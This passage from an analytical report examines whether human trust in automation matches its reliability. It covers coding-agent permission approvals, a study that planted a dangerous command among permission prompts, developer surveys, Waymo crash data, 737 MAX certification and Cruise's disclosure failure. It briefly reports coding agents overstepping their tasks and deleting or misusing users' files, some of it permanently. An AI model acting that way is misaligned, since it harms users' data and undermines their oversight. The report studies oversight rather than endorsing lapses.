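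It is also unclear how much these users changed with experience. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been willing to delegate from the start, and people who had bad experiences may have quit. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would separate these possibilities from the effect of experience.

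Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and also measures whether the work succeeded. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task. Each instruction led to about five actions by the agent when the user was a novice, and about 12 when the user was an expert. Sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users with intermediate or greater expertise.

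People therefore delegated more in the sessions where delegation worked better, as they would if their trust were calibrated. However, the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Experts may also ask for more work in each instruction.

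### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded from its February study that there is a significant "deployment overhang," meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because this rise was smooth, without jumps at new model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already have worked alone for longer.

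The smooth rise is weak evidence of unused ability, because Anthropic was improving the product throughout this period and users may have been attempting larger tasks. The typical turn also stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Anthropic also found that between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on its own employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times employees stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with calibrated trust, and it shows an overhang only if the employees could have stepped in even less without getting worse results.

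METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. For nearly all users, turns lasted 45 minutes at most. This difference does not necessarily mean that agents have unused capacity, because METR's estimate is based on how long a person would need, while turn length is how long the agent ran. If an agent finished a five-hour human task in 30 minutes, it would record a 30-minute turn even if its user had given it complete freedom.

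Anthropic argues that the two figures together suggest users give models too little latitude, though it acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. However, METR's tests had no real-world consequences, and few developers would want to leave an agent alone with important work if it had a 50% chance of failing.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning similar tasks to close or light supervision. If serious errors were no more common under light supervision, that would show that developers who supervised closely were undertrusting the agent. Until someone runs this experiment, the overhang is plausible but unproven. The February data also cover models that Anthropic has since replaced.

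### What a 97% approval rate means

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported figures that suggest the opposite problem. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic suggests that many users approve individual actions by reflex.

A high approval rate can also be correct. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about safety would approve 99.9% of requests, so users who approve 97% are rejecting far more requests than are dangerous. Users' lower approval rate for plans does not prove that they are inattentive to other requests, either. A developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different approach, but they have less reason to disagree with a command to list the files in a folder. The difference does show that users still exercise some judgment.

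The approval rate also makes the extra interruptions by experienced users less reassuring. If a turn contains four prompts and a user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each, the user will reject at least one in 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11% of turns. Turning the prompts off would remove those rejections, and interrupting in 4% more turns would not make up for them.

What matters most is whether people notice the rare request they should reject. Approval rates can't show this.

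### A planted command

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

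If real users caught dangerous requests at the testers' rate, their reviews would provide very little protection. With one dangerous request in 1,000 and a 97% approval rate, users would reject about 220 requests for each dangerous one they stopped. Dangerous requests would make up 0.100% of all requests and 0.089% of approved ones.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after answering many of them. It also resembles the complacency that researchers found in simulated cockpits. However, about 83% of testers missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. And unless the vendor chose the timing at random, some of the drop may have occurred because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50.

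The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk might read commands more carefully, and approving a command that can't hurt you is poor evidence of trust. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made the testers more careful.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing the prompts, which lets its customers run the agent for longer without interruption. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers independent evidence. It describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When people could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Yet participants had explicitly approved most of the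 actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

### What developers say about their approvals

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

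These developers reported more caution than the testers showed. They may have overstated their caution, or they may be more careful with their own files. The survey also relied on volunteers, who may be more interested in permissions than most developers.

The developers' caution depended on what the agent asked to do. When it asked to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, 77% looked more closely, and 98% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions. 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it run commands with full administrative rights. This is what Lee and See call functional specificity, although the developers' caution reflects how much damage an action could do as well as how likely the agent is to get it wrong.

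Trust was only one reason developers checked agents less. About 32% of respondents watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, as the optimistic view predicts. But one interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described testing and shipping the code without reading it. Others were tired of clicking. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants. The warning also applies to researchers who treat it as a measure of trust.

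The paper also cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If the two figures are comparable, the share of requests that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. That could mean users became less attentive, or that the agent made fewer requests worth rejecting.

Some bad approvals would happen even if people read every prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make a good decision. A few reports involved both problems. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

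The loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover what was lost. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known, but even that is too late if the files can't be restored. The reports can't show how risky auto-approval is, because people tend to report dramatic failures and nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm. In a February study, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface as irreversible, which suggests that most actions can be undone.

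### When the default changes

In August 2026, an automated check replaced permission prompts as the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Under the old default, users had to choose to let the agent run without prompts, and many did. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Those choices might have reflected impatience rather than trust. Under the new default, the agent rarely asks for permission even if the user has changed nothing, so a session with few prompts is weaker evidence that the user trusts the agent.

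Suppose 30% of users would always choose to run the agent without prompts, 20% would always choose prompts, and the other 50% keep the default. If the default changed from prompts to no prompts, the share of users running the agent without prompts would rise from 30% to 80%, although nobody's trust had changed.

The old default affected the earlier data too. Anthropic notes that auto-approval may have risen with experience partly because users changed the setting to suit preferences they already had. They may also have needed time to discover the setting.

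Sometimes an employer sets the default for its users. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees. Their reliance on the agent therefore reflects their employer's trust in it more than their own. A user who knowingly accepts the default may also be trusting Anthropic's judgment, as people do when they can't assess a technology for themselves. Switching back to manual approval is the most informative behavior under the new default because it takes some effort.

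### What developers say about trust

Surveys avoid the problem of defaults by asking developers directly. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people described how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
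| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 1% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express any trust and reports an increase from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, some of whom might well have expressed distrust in 2025, when the question was about AI's accuracy in general. One advantage of the new options is that they let developers say their trust depends on the task.

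The most common answer is also weak evidence of how much developers rely on the AI. A developer who verifies everything is not relying on it, but one who can verify everything may not do so. The paid testers, for example, could easily have read the dangerous command.

Use of agents has grown quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a short survey in April 2026 used AI agents at work every day, compared with 14% in the larger 2025 survey. But developers are selective about where they use AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. It makes sense to be selective however reliable the agent is, because developers are better able to spot mistakes in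 familiar areas, and mistakes on live systems do more harm.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. But developers with the most professional experience typically distrusted it most. Daily users may have learned that the tools work, or people who already trusted the tools may have chosen to use them daily. Experienced developers may notice more errors, or they may discount advice from any source, as the national security professionals did in the forecasting experiment. We can't tell which group's trust better matched AI's reliability without a measure of how reliable it was on each group's work.

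### Can developers tell how much AI helps?

METR's trials compared developers' beliefs with a measured result, though for speed instead of reliability. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by 40 percentage points.

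This result poses a problem for the view that experience corrects trust, because skilled developers doing familiar work were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. They did each task only once, though, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. A failed test can show a developer that a bug fix is wrong, but nothing comparable shows that a task took too long. Developers can therefore judge an agent's reliability well while misjudging its effect on speed.

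The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the developers who valued AI most were dropping out. Some declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Because the trial lacked the people and tasks for which developers expected the largest gains, METR thinks the true speedup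 was probably larger than it measured, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

The refusals show how much developers had come to depend on AI, but not whether they were right about its benefits. The first trial gives reason to doubt that they were, because its developers also believed AI was helping them.

Developers' own estimates have since become much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower median estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because people use it for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. The median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. This estimate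 does not directly contradict the trial, which measured speed and involved mostly different people.

METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier results, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though the employees may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

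## Driverless cars: crash records and public opinion

Researchers can compare public trust in driverless cars with the cars' crash record, because companies must report crashes and pollsters have asked about the cars for a decade. Most of that record concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, though staff can assist the cars remotely.

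### The crash record

The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024, leaving out freeways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

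Driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because their crashes are reported differently. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To count similar crashes for both, Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports, which left 977 incidents, then dropped those that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and thought a reasonable person might have reported 159 of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

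The result depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes were too minor to count. Of 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars, they excluded 308 as too minor, leaving 64. Human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308. That seems unlikely, since the police were involved in only 16% of the excluded crashes, and the researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable.

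| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Austin is the exception, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Even if its true rate there matched its overall rate, it would have a 16% chance of at least two crashes over that distance. In San Francisco, the human rate includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, so the 35% may understate its advantage. The mix of cities hardly matters, because Waymo's overall rate is still 67% lower if we weight the human rates by its miles in each city.

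A lower crash rate than the human average is a modest standard, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The injury figure also somewhat overstates the cars' safety, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so proving that the cars have a lower death rate would take far more miles.

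Waymo's newer figures cover 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). In Austin, where its cars had driven 21 million miles by then, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but it uses the federal reports and lists which ones it counted, so others can check the results. Its method also differs from that of IIHS. It includes more minor injuries, raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Waymo's rate and the human rate are both more than twice as high as in the IIHS study, but the percentage difference between them is almost the same. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their close agreement is better evidence than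 either result alone.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." That fits the figures for serious-injury crashes. Human drivers have crashes causing any injury between five and six times as often as Waymo's cars, and police-reportable crashes about three times as often.

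### What the record leaves out

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, but could not calculate a rate. They warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo enters later. Distrust of driverless cars in general therefore does not contradict the evidence about Waymo.

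The federal reports are also hard to use. Companies redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions and redacted some entirely. In June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds closer to those for human drivers, which should reduce trivial reports. But Teoh and colleagues, who read every description, consider that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

Crash rates also omit failures that don't cause a crash. Hundreds of Waymo cars got stuck in intersections during a December power outage, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* article in *Mass Transit*. The article also reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio and was swept into a creek.

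### How the public sees the cars

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

People can feel unsafe in driverless cars without overestimating the crash rate. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adults, 61% would feel unsafe as passengers, but only 34% thought widespread use of the cars would increase deaths and injuries. So at least 27% would feel unsafe without expecting more casualties. They may dislike having no control or be unsure what would happen.

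A survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County is better evidence of undertrust, because it asked about crash safety and Waymo has a crash record there. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. Yet Waymo's crash rate in the Los Angeles area was 71% lower than human drivers'.

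More of these residents thought driverless rides were safe from harassment or crime (23%) than thought the same of rides with Uber or Lyft drivers (17%). The USC researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it. But Waymo's crash rate includes crashes that other drivers caused, so its record should ease both worries. The result supports the view that trust lags behind performance.

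Trends also support that view. The market research company JD Power measures people's comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying one on a combined index from 0 to 100. In its *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the index was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from about 10 million at the end of 2023 to 271 million by June 2026. People did learn something about the technology, since the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026. In the lag model described earlier, *k* seems to be close to zero for most of the public, which makes sense if they neither ride in the cars nor read crash studies.

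Gallup's polls are more mixed. The Miami Herald reports that the share of Americans who see driverless vehicles as the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in a later October poll. But the share who think AI is worse than people at driving has fallen since 2023.

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis but increasingly trusted Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which they must supervise.

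More trust in Level 2 systems could be well calibrated in drivers who keep watching the road. But Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision. The public can therefore undertrust robotaxis and overtrust driver assistance at the same time. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes Greg Brannon of AAA, the American motoring association, who expected hands-on experience in low-risk settings to help ease fears of self-driving cars. The trend counts against this, since familiarity with driver assistance does not seem to have made people more comfortable with robotaxis.

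### Fear after the 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. AAA had been polling Americans on whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, which allows a rough comparison of fear before and after the crash.

The share of people afraid to ride in self-driving cars fell from 78% in one poll (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*) to 63% in the next. Korosec (2018), in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*, wrote that 20 million more drivers would trust such a car than a year earlier. Soon after the crash, the share who were afraid rose to 73% (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). Among millennials, who had led the earlier decline, it rose from 49% to 64%.

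The rise lasted at least until the next annual survey in 2019, when 71% were afraid, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*. It is less clear when it ended. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024, which suggests that fear had fallen by 2022 and then rose again. But 25% of people were unsure in 2024, compared with 7% just after the Uber crash, so AAA may have changed how people could answer. The share who would trust a self-driving car, however, had not recovered by 2022. It was 20% just after the crash, and Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* puts it at 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025.

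Uber's crash may not have caused the whole increase in fear in 2018. Other crashes, one of them fatal, made news around the same time. Fear also rose by 13 points from 2022 to 2023, more than it did in 2018. AAA usually publishes its survey early in the year, so the 2023 results probably came out months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company stopped its driverless service. Large changes in AAA's poll can evidently happen without a crash as prominent as Uber's.

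Still, the timing and size of the 2018 increase fit both Slovic's finding that bad news affects trust more than good news and the experiments in which one AI system's failure lowered trust in others. The Uber crash was weak evidence about other companies' cars, because it involved a development vehicle with an inattentive safety driver, but few people outside the industry had better evidence at the time.

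### Do rides build trust?

People who have ridden in driverless cars trust them far more than people who have not. Bishop compares the two groups using the Pew survey. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, compares them using a survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026. JD Power (2024) also compared riders with non-riders in cities that had robotaxis.

| Survey | Measure | Riders | Non-riders |
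|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power | Confident in riding | 76% | 20% nationally, 34% in robotaxi cities |

Riders are self-selected, because people who are afraid of the cars rarely choose to ride in them. This evidence therefore supports the view that experience makes people's trust match the cars' reliability less strongly than it appears to.

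By Batur and Pendyala's figures, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely to ride as uncomfortable people for self-selection to explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Riders are 7% of adults, with about 5% of all adults being comfortable riders and 2% uncomfortable riders. Comfortable non-riders make up about 19.5% of all adults, and uncomfortable non-riders make up 73.5%. If no ride ever changed anyone's mind, then about 20% of comfortable people (5 in every 24.5) have chosen to ride, compared with 2.6% of uncomfortable people (2 in every 75.5).

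People aged 25 to 44 are more than ten times as likely to have ridden in a driverless car as people 65 and older, and adults with graduate degrees are nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Comfort with the cars probably affects the decision to ride at least as directly as age or education does, so the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could exist even if riding had no effect.

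A better test would be to survey the same people before and after their first ride. The closest to this is JD Power (2023), a survey in which riders recalled how their trust had changed. In it, 47% of riders said they gained trust during a ride, and ITS Digest reports that 51% kept an already high level of trust. So about half of the riders trusted the cars beforehand, which confirms the self-selection, but many of the others seem to have changed their minds. However, people's memories of their earlier attitudes are unreliable, and riders who disliked the experience may have been less likely to answer.

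Comparing cities partly avoids the problem of self-selection, because few people choose where to live based on robotaxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in those areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. In JD Power's 2024 figures, confidence was 14 points higher among non-riders in robotaxi cities than among non-riders nationally, even though the keenest people in those cities had probably already become riders and so were not in the comparison.

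However, Waymo chooses its cities, and it may choose places where people already like new technology. San Francisco could have been friendlier to robotaxis than Cleveland before either had any. Polls in the same city before and after a launch would help to separate the two explanations, and Denver could be a test case. In Axios' *Poll* of 400 likely Denver voters in August 2026, 10% had ridden in a robotaxi, 32% had not but were likely to, and 58% had not and were unlikely to. Waymo plans to open its Denver service to the public by the end of 2026, so pollsters could repeat the question in 2027.

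The city comparisons and riders' recollections suggest that exposure to driverless cars raises trust in them, but probably by much less than the 51-point gap in Batur and Pendyala's survey.

### What a passenger can learn

Even if rides raise trust, passengers can learn little from them about how often the cars crash. Over 1,000 five-mile rides, a passenger would have a 99.4% chance of never being in a police-reportable crash at Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, and a 98.0% chance at the human rate of 4.06.

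Passengers also get some evidence of safety from seeing whether the car brakes smoothly, yields to pedestrians and handles roadworks, since a car that does these things badly may well crash more often. But they could come to trust a smooth car just as much if it crashed three times as often. Under the causal definition of warranted trust, only the part of their trust that depends on the car's actual safety is warranted. Riders' trust in Waymo may match its safety record better than non-riders' trust does, but this would be partly luck.

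This is a problem for the optimistic view, which assumes that people see the failures that matter. Such trust could also become overtrust if a less careful company offered equally pleasant rides. The pessimistic view predicts that passengers will stop paying attention, which does little harm in a robotaxi that does not depend on them to take over. Reduced caution matters more outside the car. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as others to say they would step out more readily in front of a driverless car than in front of one with a human driver. Pedestrians who do this are relying on the car, and they may not know which company operates it.

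### Concerns that safety does not settle

Some opposition to driverless cars has little to do with crash rates. Hawkins, in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*, reports a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people in which 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi. Asking people to assume that the cars were "100 percent safe" barely changed their answers. This is some of the best evidence for the view that trust depends on institutions and values, but it is not conclusive, because people may have been unable to take the assumption seriously or may simply prefer to drive.

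The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) describes research by Behram Wali of UC San Diego, who analyzed answers from 4,631 US adults and found widespread fear that robotaxis would eliminate jobs and worsen income inequality. Better crash figures would not address this fear, and might strengthen it by helping robotaxis spread faster.

Political groups in the same city also view the same cars differently. In the *Chronicle*'s poll of 1,077 San Francisco voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively. The figures were 54% and 10% among moderates, and 25% and 30% among progressives. Differences in age or ridership could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

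Other polls suggest that people would accept the cars under certain conditions. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports support for letting Waymo test its cars there only if a human driver stays behind the wheel.

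Riding in driverless cars does not seem to reduce the desire for human control over them. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and as many wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want both, although they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transportation. The wish for community oversight fits the view that people care about who has power over a technology as well as how well it works.

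The manual control people want could make them more willing to ride, just as people in the forecasting experiments accepted a model more readily once they could adjust its predictions. Those adjustments were small, and participants did better overall. But a passenger who grabs the wheel in an emergency would face the problem Bainbridge described, of taking over suddenly and out of practice, which could make the ride more dangerous.

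## Whether companies and regulators can judge reliability better than individuals

A passenger can take 1,000 robotaxi rides without learning much about how often the cars crash, but the company that runs them can count crashes across its whole fleet. The maker of a coding agent can also pool records from all its users. Companies and regulators therefore have much more evidence than any individual, but it helps them only if they hear about the failures and the system doesn't change too much while they collect it.

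### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a share *F* of tasks, independently of one another. The chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *F* is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *F*) is about −*F* when *F* is small, this simplifies to:

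*F* ≈ 3/*n*

After one user sees 1,000 tasks completed without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If 10,000 users with the same record pooled their data, they would have 10 million tasks without a failure, and the upper bound would fall to 3 failures in 10 million tasks.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used this formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google, whose project later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

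Any death during the test lengthens it. By the same method, a fleet with one death would need to drive about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two would need 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is low enough, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would be harder to measure, because cars that were twice as safe would have to drive twice as far to produce 96 deaths.

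Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous cars match them. IIHS could therefore find a clear difference in injury crashes from 50 million miles of Waymo's driving but could conclude nothing about deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles by June 2026 come close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they would show that Waymo matched the human death rate of the time only if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars.

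This creates a problem for regulators who want proof before they allow a system on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are in use. The problem is worse in aviation, where, as Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe.

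### The Boeing 737 MAX

When tests can't show that a system is safe enough, regulators have to judge its design and the maker's analysis of what could go wrong. The FAA relied too heavily on Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

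The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS fault within seconds and correct it. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the movement of the nose but not the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots didn't face the other alarms that went off in the real cockpits. During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to work at low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about this change.

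The FAA also had a warning. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. It may have expected the fix to arrive before another crash, but the second plane went down about three months after the estimate. The FAA had better evidence than individual passengers, who could not have made such an estimate, but at this stage it made the mistake of relying on the plane despite that evidence.

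### Cruise and the missing footage

Robotaxi regulators also depend on what companies tell them. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise, which General Motors controlled, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

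California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the day after the crash, but Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm also concluded that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators.

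Extending the 3/*n* rule shows why disclosure matters. If a regulator hears about only a fraction *f* of failures, a record with no known failures gives an upper bound of 3/(*fn*). Suppose a company reports 3 million miles without a serious failure. If the regulator expects to hear about every failure, the upper bound is one per million miles. If the regulator later suspects that the company reports only a quarter of its failures, the bound rises to four per million, even though the cars have driven no differently. Discovering a hidden crash therefore weakens the record more than a reported crash would, because it gives the regulator reason to doubt the rest of the record.

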